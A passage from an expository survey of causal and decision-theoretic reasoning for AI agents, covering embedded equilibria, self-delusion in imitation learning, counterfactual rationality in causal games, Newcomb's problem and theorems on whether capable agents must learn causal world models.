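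An embedded equilibrium adds a shared rule for judging these untried actions, based on how the agents' policies might be related. If the rule is that everyone else's policy stays fixed, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If the rule is that both players always make the same choice, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

The main theorems say where agents end up if they plan optimally with such beliefs:

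| Setting | Extra assumption | Agents come arbitrarily close to |
|---|---|---|
| Endlessly repeated game, all moves visible | None | A subjective embedded equilibrium |
| Same | All agents have the same predictive model | The behaviour of an approximate embedded equilibrium |
| Same | Each agent treats all policies, including its own, as unrelated | The behaviour of an approximate Nash equilibrium |
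| Partly hidden moves, unknown rewards | None | A subjective embedded equilibrium that allows for correlated private information |

All four results require each agent's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the actual universe positive probability. This is hard to arrange because the actual universe includes the agent, whose policy depends on its beliefs. Adding that policy to the hypotheses changes the beliefs, which can change the policy again. The agent must also give every possible history positive probability, so that it can evaluate actions it will never take.

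Meulemans and colleagues solve the first problem with a predictor that can make predictions about universes whose agents use it. They prove that this predictor exists, but no computer could run it, and all the agents have to use the same one. They expect practical approximations to lack the grain of truth, and leave open how much of the theory would still hold for them.

The result in the last row of the table is also weaker than it looks, because any combination of deterministic policies in that setting is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change to its policy would be disastrous, and so never find out that it is wrong. We can therefore predict little about what agents will do from knowing that they will reach such an equilibrium.

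In the same general setting, a dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies each of its moves. It cooperates because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other agent's, which is the same mistake as thinking that robot A's route determines robot B's. Yet it may behave the same way as an embedded agent that correctly believes it is facing a copy.

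Another theorem shows that under AIXI-style priors, which favour simple universes, an agent's beliefs about itself are always linked to its beliefs about its environment. For some pairs of policy and environment, the similarity is arbitrarily large. A decision to cooperate would depend on how similar the particular agents are, which the theorem doesn't determine.

### Self-prediction and similarity in trained models

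Weis and colleagues, from the same team, built a practical version of the self-predicting agent. A neural network learns to predict the agent's actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses the network to simulate possible futures, shifts its behaviour towards the actions that turn out better, and retrains the network on the results. If the network became a perfect predictor, a stable point of this process would be a subjective embedded equilibrium.

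These are the agents that pushed each other into cooperating through mutual extortion. Their cooperation is little evidence for the third view, because agents with an ordinary learning algorithm and no self-prediction also cooperated.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests the idea more directly by giving language models a score for how similar the other player is to them. As the score rose, the models' written reasoning more often included the argument that similar players will choose alike, in up to 96% of cases. The models mostly presented cooperation as the best way to serve their own interests and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players.

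Some models, including GPT models, tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100% similarity. Others read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, an assumption that gives 5/7 with the payoffs above. Language models therefore don't share a single decision theory. However, a model's written reasons may not determine its choice.

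### The causal theorist's answer

Causal decision theorists accept that one copy's choice is evidence about the other's, but deny that this is a reason to cooperate. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. In their view, an agent that cooperates gains evidence that the other copy will too, but it cannot affect the other copy's choice, so it only loses one or two points.

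The usual reply is that copies who reason evidentially get 3 each, while copies who reason causally get 1 each. A causal theorist can answer that each cooperator was lucky to face another cooperator and would have got 5 by defecting. But no copy in this game can get 5, because a program that defects against its copy also faces a defector.

Game theory makes the causal position more precise. In Robert Aumann's 1987 account of rationality, a complete description of the world includes what every player does. A player is Bayes rational if its action has the highest expected payoff given what it believes about the others' actions. This account doesn't specify what would happen if the player acted differently. With an added causal structure that specifies this, a player is causally rational if no other action would have led to a better expected result. The two standards agree if changing one player's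 action would not change what the others do, a condition called causal independence.

Copies that can't observe each other satisfy this condition. A copy about to cooperate expects the other to cooperate too. With that belief held fixed, it would get 5 instead of 3 by defecting, so cooperating fails both standards. A copy about to defect expects the other to defect, and would get 0 instead of 1 by cooperating, so defecting passes both.

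Translucent players don't satisfy the condition. If the chance of detection is 0.8, a player who expects the other to cooperate would get 5 − 4 × 0.8 = 1.8 on average by defecting, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating is then causally rational but not Bayes rational.

The equivalence result does not settle the argument about copies. Evidential theorists agree that the copies are causally independent, and recommend cooperation anyway.

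The three theories agree that a developer who writes one program for both players should make it cooperate. The developer can intervene on the program, which sets both choices at once. The intervention do(program cooperates) gives each copy a payoff of 3, and do(program defects) gives each copy 1. However, if the developer gives the copies causal decision theory and leaves the choice to them, they will defect. To get cooperation in a single round, the developer has to program the action directly, change the payoffs or give the copies a different decision theory.

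## Should an agent treat its own action as an intervention?

A developer is outside the agent's program, but an agent that is still deciding is part of it. When the agent applies the do-operator to its own action, it is making a modelling choice that can be wrong.

The second rule of do-calculus implies that intervening on an action and conditioning on it give the same prediction unless an open path runs from the action back through its causes to the outcome. If there is such a path, the right treatment depends on what lies on it. If the path contains a fact the agent does not know, the agent should treat its action as an intervention. If it contains an inclination of the agent's, the agent should do the same, but only after taking the inclination into account. If it contains a policy that others have predicted, treating the action as an intervention discards the link between the action and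 those predictions, which the agent needs, and researchers still disagree about what to do instead.

### A fact the agent does not know

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from a record that includes the expert's picks and their results but omits what the expert knew.

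As a predictor, the model does well. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once it sees the expert's pick it correctly expects a prize. The trouble starts when the model takes the expert's place. It picks box 1 at random and then conditions on its own pick. In its data, nobody opens box 1 unless the prize is there, so it becomes certain of winning:

P(prize | picks box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(picks box 1)) = 1/2

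Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. The prize's location confounds the expert's pick and the result. The do-operator cuts the arrow from the location to the pick, which is correct because the model picked without knowing the location. If the model could see the location, conditioning on it would block the path and the two calculations would agree.

Self-delusion does more damage when choices repeat. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model that imitates the expert picks machine 3 first. Its belief that machine 3 is the best starts at 0.2 and then changes as follows:

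| Result of the first pick | Belief if the pick counts as evidence | Belief if the pick is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 3 pays | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Machine 3 does not pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The deluded model grows more confident in machine 3 even when the machine pays nothing, because it treats its own pick as an expert's recommendation. Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. When the method treated picks as evidence, two of the runs settled on a wrong machine, and one of these chose it 19 times and won only five times. When the method treated picks as interventions, every run chose the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds. Six short runs only illustrate the difference, but the table shows why it arises.

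The same problem can affect a language model, because its own output becomes part of the text it continues from. Suppose a model lacks information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The people who wrote its training data usually had a reason to name an author, so the model may continue as if there were a reason for its guess too. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small if the rest of the conversation is informative about the hidden facts, and large if it is not.

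### Models that simulate agents

The unknown fact can also be what kind of agent is acting. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose.

Suppose a model learns a game from players who pick at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Two thirds of winners therefore started with a heart, so a model told to play like a winner will start with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would always win, because it would keep picking diamonds, as every winner who started that way did. The model undervalues the diamond because it evaluates its first move as if a random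 player would make the next two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

Douglas and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the model on its own winning games. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. They prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy in games where the player can see the full state.

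Douglas and colleagues also tested whether retraining reduces self-delusion. They trained a small model to open a simulated padlock, using records of experts who knew the code, part of which changed from game to game. The model came to predict that the lock would open once it had set the switches, even though it did not have the code. They then retrained it on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. The gap between its predictions and the truth, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining could not supply the code.

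Ortega and colleagues, by contrast, warn that retraining a language model on text it wrote itself would confirm its delusions. The two claims are compatible because the padlock records include what happened after each attempt, whereas a web page that repeats a model's guess contains no sign that the guess was wrong.

Ortega and colleagues propose a different solution, counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's next action and then takes an action of its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done at that point, and the model learns from that answer. This requires an expert to be available throughout training. With recordings alone, the method fails once the model departs from what the expert did, because the recording does not show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues leave that case open.

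*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from larger language models. Models kept a running total of numbers they looked up in a list, and the researchers edited the record of the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

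Sinha and colleagues do not describe this as self-delusion, and nothing about the task was hidden. The models plausibly took a record full of mistakes as evidence of a careless author and continued in the same style, which would make this case closer to the card game than to the boxes. If so, the immunity of reasoning models is encouraging, but in this task they could recompute everything from the text, and reasoning cannot recover a fact that the text does not contain.

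Treating one's own actions as interventions also doesn't remove every confounder from an expert's records. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots to imitate an expert in a maze. The expert could see which way its body was facing. The imitator had only a compass, whose reading depended on both that direction and an unseen wind. The compass is a collider, so using it opens a path between the expert's turns and the wind. Imitators that used every sensor almost never reached the goal, because the wind was different when they were deployed. The paper's methods, which decide which readings to ignore using a causal graph that someone has to supply, achieved 90% of the expert's success rate on average.

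### An inclination that carries information

The model's random pick gave no information about where the prize was, but an agent's first impulse can be more informative. For example, a negotiator may feel uneasy about an offer because of a detail they noticed but could not name.

In *Counterfactual Rationality* (2025), Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim build a version of the prisoner's dilemma around such impulses. The work appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *A Causal Approach to Game Theory*. Each prisoner's circumstances, such as the skill of their lawyer, are favourable with probability 0.4. The prisoners cannot observe their circumstances, which affect both their sentences and their impulses.

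In one possible world, prisoners have good instincts, meaning that they feel inclined to cooperate when their circumstances are favourable and to defect when their circumstances are unfavourable. In the other, their inclinations are reversed. The prison sentences for any given actions and circumstances are the same in both worlds.

If the prisoners ignore their inclinations, both worlds reduce to the same payoff matrix. Each gets −1.0 if both cooperate and −1.9 if both defect. If only one defects, that one gets −0.5 and the other −7.0. Defecting is the only equilibrium. But the prisoners can also let their inclinations guide them:

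| What both prisoners do | Payoff to each with good instincts | Payoff to each with bad instincts |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Follow their inclinations | 0 | −2.4 |
| Act against their inclinations | −2.4 | 0 |

An experimenter who only assigns actions to the prisoners cannot tell the two worlds apart, however many times they repeat the experiment. They also have to record what each prisoner was about to do. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a procedure that interrupts the agent just before it acts, records the intended action, and then chooses the actual action at random. The experimenter can then use the log to see how well each action works out for each intended action.

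Suppose the prisoners have bad instincts and one of them acts against their own. If the other feels inclined to cooperate, they get 0 by defecting and −8.8 by cooperating. If they feel inclined to defect, they get 0 by cooperating and −6.0 by defecting. They should therefore also do the opposite of what they feel like doing. No outcome in the game gives more than 0, so neither prisoner can gain by switching, and acting against their instincts is an equilibrium too.

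Maiti and colleagues call the result counterfactual rationality, because the agent considers what would happen if it did something other than what it was about to do. Their general model of a single round is the causal normal form game, which consists of a structural causal model, the agents' rewards, and a list of the kinds of action open to each agent: following its inclination, ignoring it, or choosing an action based on it.

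An agent can still treat its action as an intervention. The prisoner computes P(outcome | do(action), inclination), which treats the action as an intervention and the inclination as an observation. Circumstances can affect the choice only through the inclination, so conditioning on the inclination blocks that path. The same reasoning weakens the evidential case against harmless smoking. If the gene makes people smoke only by giving them a craving, someone who has noticed the craving learns nothing more about the gene by smoking.

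It also departs less from game theory than Maiti and colleagues suggest when they call following instinct "irrational". Game theorists have long studied players with private information, and an inclination can be private information. The equilibrium at −1.9 is the correct prediction only for prisoners who ignore their inclinations.

As with other private information, a player can be worse off if others know that it will use its inclination. In another of Maiti and colleagues' examples, player 1 gets 0 in equilibrium if it can only follow or ignore its inclination. If it can also act against its inclination, doing so becomes its best choice whatever player 2 does. Player 2 expects this and changes its own play, and both end up with −1. Maiti and colleagues therefore add a preliminary game in which each agent decides which kinds of action to allow itself, and they prove that the combined game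 always has an equilibrium. But the preliminary game assumes that the others know what each agent has ruled out. Privately resolving not to act against its inclination would not help player 1, because player 2 would have no reason to respond.

### Inclinations over many rounds

The effect persists when the game repeats. *Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) pits tit-for-tat against a prisoner who follows instinct. When the instincts are good, tit-for-tat averages −3.56 per round and the instinctive prisoner averages −0.08. When they are bad, the averages are −1.56 and −4.28, respectively. Copying the other prisoner's last move works poorly in this game because that move reflected circumstances that have since changed.

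A Markov game is a game over many steps in which the agents' actions also change a shared state. A causal Markov game adds hidden factors that affect the agents' inclinations as well as their rewards and the next state. In *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim prove that almost any Markov game is consistent with two such causal games, where following inclination does arbitrarily better than the Nash equilibrium in one and arbitrarily worse in the other. The proof constructs the hidden factors to produce this result, so it shows that the gap is possible but not that it is common.

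Their learning algorithms find an equilibrium by treating each agent's inclination as private information, as is usual in game theory. One of them works even if an agent never learns what the other was inclined to do. Both agents first act at random for a long time, and the algorithm then separates the rewards into the parts due to each of the other agent's possible inclinations. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained this way lost almost nothing over 10,000 rounds, while tit-for-tat lost about 35,000 points against it and constant defection about 23,000. But the method works only if the opponent is willing to act at random during training, and a rival may not be.

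Maiti and Bareinboim also simulated agents that chase targets in gusts of wind. The wind moved the targets, pushed the agents and blocked their sensors. Agents that could use their "natural action", which included the push from the wind, scored higher than agents that could not. In one of the two tasks, the advantage grew from 3.09 with no gusts to 29.39 with three or more. The other agents never received this extra signal, so the comparison measures the signal's value as much as the value of causal reasoning.

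This limits where the idea applies to AI. If the part of a program that makes the final decision already has every input that shaped the program's first impulse, the impulse adds no new information. Noting an impulse is useful when the part making the decision has less information than the part that formed the impulse, for example when software makes the final decision after a doctor has formed a hunch.

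### A negative result with leaders and followers

*Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (Thumm, 2026) extended the idea to games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds, and found no benefit. It tested 50 randomly generated games and another 50 from five hand-made types meant to favour causal reasoning. In all 100, total welfare was the same as in the ordinary leader–follower equilibrium. Leaders chose to follow instinct in 96% of cases, but instinct led them to the same actions as deliberation would have.

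Thumm explains that the follower responds to what the leader does, not to the kind of reasoning behind it. The leader ignores a poor instinct, and a good one leads to the same action as deliberation. Thumm concludes that causal reasoning loses its advantages in any equilibrium where all agents respond optimally to one another.

That conclusion is too strong. The causal prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample, because the prisoners can still benefit from acting against their inclinations when they move in sequence. Suppose instincts are bad, prisoner 1 moves first, and prisoner 2 sees the move. Both defect and get −1.9 if they ignore their inclinations, but both get 0 if they act against them. Since 0 is the highest payoff in the game, each is then responding optimally to the other.

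The difference is that in the prisoner's dilemma, the inclinations reveal which action will do best in the particular case, so no fixed action can do as well. Thumm's explanation assumes that a good instinct only points to the action that is best on average, which a leader can find by deliberating. The 100 games are therefore evidence that giving agents instincts does not help by itself, but not evidence about games in which instinct reveals something that deliberation cannot.

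### An action that others have predicted

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that treats its action as an intervention takes the contents of the closed box as fixed, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. But such agents nearly always find the closed box empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows where the problem arises, using the kind of graph that Hammond and colleagues use for games. An arrow runs from the agent's policy to its action, and a separate path runs from the policy through the predictor's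 mechanism to the prediction. Intervening on the action cuts the arrow from the policy, which leaves the action unconnected to the prediction.

Intervening on the policy keeps both arrows, so the prediction changes along with the action. The policy of taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The policy of taking both is worth $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million, or $11,000 on average. This is ordinary causal reasoning, applied to the policy instead of the action. The announced lottery in the job market was similar, because the firm responded to the workers' policy.

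The calculation works only if the prediction depends on the policy. Suppose the predictor looks only at which company built the agent. If the company is the same whatever policy the agent has, do(policy) leaves the prediction unchanged, and the agent should take both boxes.

Intervening on the policy also avoids a paradox. Suppose both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the result of the prediction before it chooses. It could do the opposite of whatever the predictor expected, so no predictor could be reliable. MacDermott and colleagues make the prediction depend on the agent's policy, for instance on what it would do if it saw the million. There is no causal loop because the policy comes first, then the prediction, then the action.

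In this transparent version, choosing a policy is not enough. An agent that sees the million and then picks the best policy given what it sees will still take both boxes. To do well, it has to choose the policy that was best before it saw anything, as in the loan example, where the borrower already has the money. MacDermott and colleagues compare the possible calculations:

| What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
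|---|---|---|---|
| Intervenes on its action, given what it sees | Takes both | Takes both | Defects |
| Conditions on its action, given what it sees | Takes one | Takes both | Cooperates |
| Intervenes on its policy | Takes one | Takes one | Defects |
| Conditions on its policy | Takes one | Takes one | Cooperates |
| Intervenes on the function behind its policy | Takes one | Takes one | Cooperates |

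### Where the disagreement remains

In the last column, an agent that intervenes on its own policy still defects. The two copies get their policies from the same source code, but each has its own physical policy, and changing one does not change the other. To affect both, the intervention has to act on something they share. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats the decision as an intervention on the output of the decision function, which is a logical fact and not a physical event.

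MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say how an agent would learn the effects of changing a function's output everywhere at once. One could in principle learn the effects of a policy by assigning policies at random to many similar agents and observing how predictors respond, but no comparable experiment exists for changing a function's output. They suggest conditioning on the policy as an adequate substitute, since it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from functional decision theory only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined.

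A causal decision theorist can object to the policy intervention even in Newcomb's problem. By the time the agent faces the boxes, the predictor has already fixed their contents, so a change of policy affects them no more than a change of action does. On this view, do(policy) is useful to a developer, or to an agent that can bind itself in advance. MacDermott and colleagues agree that causal agents would accept such a binding commitment if offered one early enough. It remains disputed whether an agent that never made the commitment should act as if it had.

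Ortega and colleagues insist that agents treat their actions as interventions, while Meulemans and colleagues want agents to condition on them. Marcus Hutter is an author of both papers. The advice conflicts less than it appears to, because the agents have different models. The agent in the box game is deluded because its model describes an expert who knew where the prize was, but the agent picked without knowing. An agent with an accurate model of itself would know that its pick was random, so conditioning on the pick would leave the odds at 1/2.

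An agent with an accurate self-model can therefore condition on its action without drawing false conclusions from it, and can still use the action as evidence about its copies. But few agents can count on having an accurate self-model. A model trained on other people's behaviour starts with a description of those people. Until it has learned enough from its own behaviour, treating its actions as interventions protects it from mistaking their knowledge for its own, but it also makes the model ignore whatever its choice reveals about agents that run the same program.

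## Does a capable agent need a causal model of its actions?

An agent with an accurate model of itself and its surroundings can avoid many of these mistakes. Capable agents might end up with such a model even if nobody gives them one. Developers could then skip drawing causal graphs, and might even recover a graph from an agent's behavior.

Two theorems from Google DeepMind support a qualified version of the claim that a capable agent needs a causal model of its actions. The first, from 2024, concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment, and the second, from 2025, concerns agents that pursue long sequences of goals. Only the 2025 theorem covers the effects of an agent's own actions, and it does not cover other agents that learn.

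### Adapting to change

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what the change is, and the agent has to choose well without practice. Each change is an intervention that fixes a variable or remaps its values (swapping yes and no, for example), or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

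If the agent has no regret under any such change, its policies determine the causal graph over all the variables that affect its utility, directly or indirectly, and their probabilities. If the agent has a little regret, its policies determine an approximate model, whose graph may lack some weak arrows. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find a good policy after any of these changes.

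Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so judging their risks well requires knowing how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

The theorem applies only if at least one change alters which decision is best, since otherwise an agent could succeed by always doing the same thing. The proof also fails for a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects how widely the utility varies but not its average.

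### Finding the point where a choice flips

The proof works by finding mixtures of changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the delivery robot example, suppose robot A has to guess robot B's route and scores 1 for a correct guess. B takes the side route with probability 0.9 after an alert and 0.1 without one. An observer who knows how A is scored, but knows nothing about B, wants to recover these two probabilities from A's guesses.

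The observer tells A that someone will sound the alert with probability q, and will otherwise hold B in the main corridor. A's expected scores are:

Guess "side route": 0.9q

Guess "main corridor": 0.1q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.9q

The two are equal at q = 5/9, so a perfect guesser switches there. If B takes the side route after an alert with probability p, the guesser switches at q = 1/(2p), so an observer who sees the switch at 5/9 can infer that p is 0.9. A similar test with the alert silenced gives a probability of 0.1. Because these probabilities differ, the alert must affect B's route.

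In a larger system, the observer starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back through their causes. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the same intuition, that an agent able to control its utility despite disturbances must account for whatever affects that utility, then whatever affects those causes, and so on.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They measured how errors in the recovered graph and probabilities varied with regret, and compared these errors with those from random guessing. The experiment used simulated data to check the procedure, so it isn't evidence about trained agents. The check is also limited because two variables allow only three possible graphs.

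The theorem concerns the information in an agent's policies, not how the agent stores or uses it. A lookup table with the right decision for every change would also satisfy the theorem. For a large environment the table would be enormous, so a compact causal model seems more likely, but the proof does not show this.

The agent must also be extremely competent, because it has to cope with changes to every variable, including those it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes will have learned only part of the causal model.

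### Decisions that affect nothing else

Robot A's guess has no effect on B, as the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision affects its utility directly but does not affect anything else that matters to its utility. This assumption holds for forecasting and diagnosis but not for driving and negotiating.

The theorem therefore implies that an excellent weather forecaster must know what causes the weather, but not that an excellent driver must know what braking does. Robot A could predict B's route perfectly without knowing what B would do if A blocked its way.

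The changes in the theorem are also like post-policy interventions, so the theorem doesn't require an agent to know how other agents would adapt if they knew about a change.

Richens and Everitt expected that others could extend the result to decisions that affect the environment, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. However, in an earlier workshop version that year, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, the observer must already know the decision's direct effects.

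In one of the workshop paper's examples, an agent controls a sprinkler. It knows the month, is rewarded if the grass is wet, and is penalized for running the sprinkler. The observer must already know how rain and the sprinkler affect the grass, and can then work out from the agent's choices how likely rain is in each month. The most relevant knowledge here is what the agent's action directly causes, and the proof assumes this rather than deriving it.

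Ceriscioli and Mohan also give conditions under which an observer can use one robust agent to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for every other agent in the environment. But these policies are good predictions of the other agents' behaviour only if those agents behave optimally.

### Pursuing long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act repeatedly. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the state and receives goals such as "reach the lift, then the loading bay, then the charger". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

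Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each P with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to make the agent choose between two bets. Suppose that B's policy is fixed and that B backs up with probability 0.7 when A blocks a corridor. The observer gives A the goal of pressing either a green or a red button, then blocking B ten times. If A pressed green, it succeeds if B backs up at most k times; if it pressed red, it succeeds if B backs up more than k times.

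B backs up at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62. If A is competent, it therefore presses red when k is 6 and green when k is 7. A switches at seven out of ten, so the observer estimates P as 0.7. More attempts would allow a finer estimate, which is why the error shrinks as the goals get deeper.

| Probability P | Goal depth n | Shortfall δ | Largest possible error |
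|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

The third row describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it achieves that rate on goals of depth 501, its choices must contain as much information as a perfect agent's choices on goals of depth 51. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability itself, so an agent could be very capable without knowing that its action has a rare side effect.

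By contrast, an observer may learn nothing about the transition probabilities from an agent that cares only about the next step, even if the agent always chooses optimally. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent whose choices would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall was at most 4%.

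### How causal the recovered model is

The 2025 theorem covers what happens after each action, but not why it happens. Suppose A blocks the corridor, B backs up and a third robot, C, stops, all within one time step. A can learn how often this happens without knowing whether A or B caused C to stop. The cause would matter if someone replaced B. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

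*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires the agent to do well only on average across the test goals and allows it to choose at random. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If the agent's expected success is within 3% of the best possible, it picks the worse side at most 4% of the time. For a bet of 0.55 against 0.45, the same shortfall allows it to do so up to 16.5% of the time, so close bets reveal less about what the agent knows.

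Treating the recovered probabilities as the effects of interventions also requires assuming that choosing action a has at least approximately the same consequences as do(a). Nayebi states this assumption explicitly. It is doubtful if B runs a copy of A's program, so in that case we cannot use the theorem to decide whether A should treat its action as an intervention.

Nayebi also proves that the recovered model stops at the second of Pearl's three levels. Even a perfect one does not generally determine counterfactuals.

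The knowledge an agent needs also depends on its goals. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its goals never test. For example, a robot whose goals never depend on B can achieve all of them while knowing nothing about B.

### Hidden states and agents that learn

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment and to agents that randomize their choices. The theorem requires the agent's shortfall to be below one half, because an agent can keep its shortfall to at most one half by tossing a coin to pick between the two bets, and nothing can be learned from its choices.

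The extension to hidden states is limited because it relies on goals about the true state, which the agent may not be able to see. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice and then acts at random, and it may reach its goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that an agent with goals only about its own observations could be optimal without knowing the hidden dynamics.

Nayebi reaches a more modest conclusion about hidden states. Different hidden dynamics can look the same on every goal up to a given depth, so good performance does not reveal which one is real. A successful agent must still have a memory that distinguishes between past experiences that require clearly different predictions.

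*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers environments that share a structure but differ in a hidden factor. The agent has to infer this factor from experience, so any model of its particular environment must be in its memory. The hidden factor could be an unfamiliar robot's policy, as long as that policy doesn't change.

Other agents that learn are a harder case. Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes and Nayebi all assume that the transition probabilities never change. This assumption fails if B keeps learning.

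It is hard to restore the assumption by treating B's parameters as part of the state, because A can't see them and they have an enormous number of possible values. The proofs of the 2025 theorem and its extensions also require that the agent can get from any state to any other, which fails if B learns something that A cannot make it unlearn. These theorems don't establish that an agent must know how other agents learn in order to do well among them, though it may be true.

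### Answering causal questions and acting on the answers

None of these theorems establishes which existing agents meet its conditions. Language models scored well on tests of causal reasoning by 2024, as Richens and Everitt note, but researchers disputed whether the models were really reasoning causally. A model may also correctly answer a question about an intervention but fail to use the answer when it acts.

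Wu and Lu (2026) test both abilities in *CauProphet*. CauProphet is a language-model agent that stores causal hypotheses from earlier tasks, along with the evidence for and against each one and the conditions under which it holds. For a new task, it combines the relevant hypotheses with current evidence. A separate tool compares rival causal graphs and suggests observations that would tell them apart.

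Most of the tests used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from 2026. The main baselines were ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

To test causal analysis, Wu and Lu gave the agents 800 observations from each of three systems with known causes. CauProphet's effect estimates had the lowest average error in all three systems, and it got the direction of the effect right in all nine evaluations. In the system with eleven variables, ReAct found a valid set of variables to adjust for, which is the step that takes causal knowledge, but it got the direction of the effect wrong every time.

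CauProphet was tested in a simulated drone adventure, where the agent has to choose interventions with only partial information. It survived longer on average than both baselines in all three scenarios, and won every run in the two that contained traps. A version that kept the tools for causal calculation but lost the stored hypotheses, task-specific beliefs and graph comparison did worse, so being able to calculate causal effects was not enough. There were only three runs per scenario, and survival is an indirect measure of whether an agent chose informative interventions.

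Wu and Lu also report results from tasks closer to real work:

| Test | CauProphet | ReAct | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking stocks by next-day return (correlation × 100) | 5.149 | 4.455 | 4.195 |
| Forecasts: top answer correct, before the outcome | 28.6% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Forecasts: top answer correct, on the final day | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Scientific analysis: choice of variables | 87.7% | 82.9% | 88.7% |

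In the stock test, a version of ReAct with a text memory scored 4.106, so memory alone does not explain CauProphet's advantage. The forecasting advantage is less certain, because it comes from only 24 questions and disappeared by the final day. In both tests, as in the 2024 theorem, the agent's answer has no effect on the outcome, so the results are evidence about understanding the world but not about understanding one's own effects on it.

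Wu and Lu also ran a few case studies with Claude Opus 5.5, a more recent model, including four forecasts of real events. Each was a single request with no baseline, so they show how the system works but not how much it helps.

### Predicting other players

None of CauProphet's tests involves predicting how another agent will respond. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by having a language model draw a causal graph of how an opponent decides. The graph starts with an arrow from each thing the model can observe to the opponent's action. After each round, the model writes a guess about why the opponent acted as it did, and the system turns the guess into intermediate variables, such as the opponent's beliefs. It keeps the variables that come up most often.

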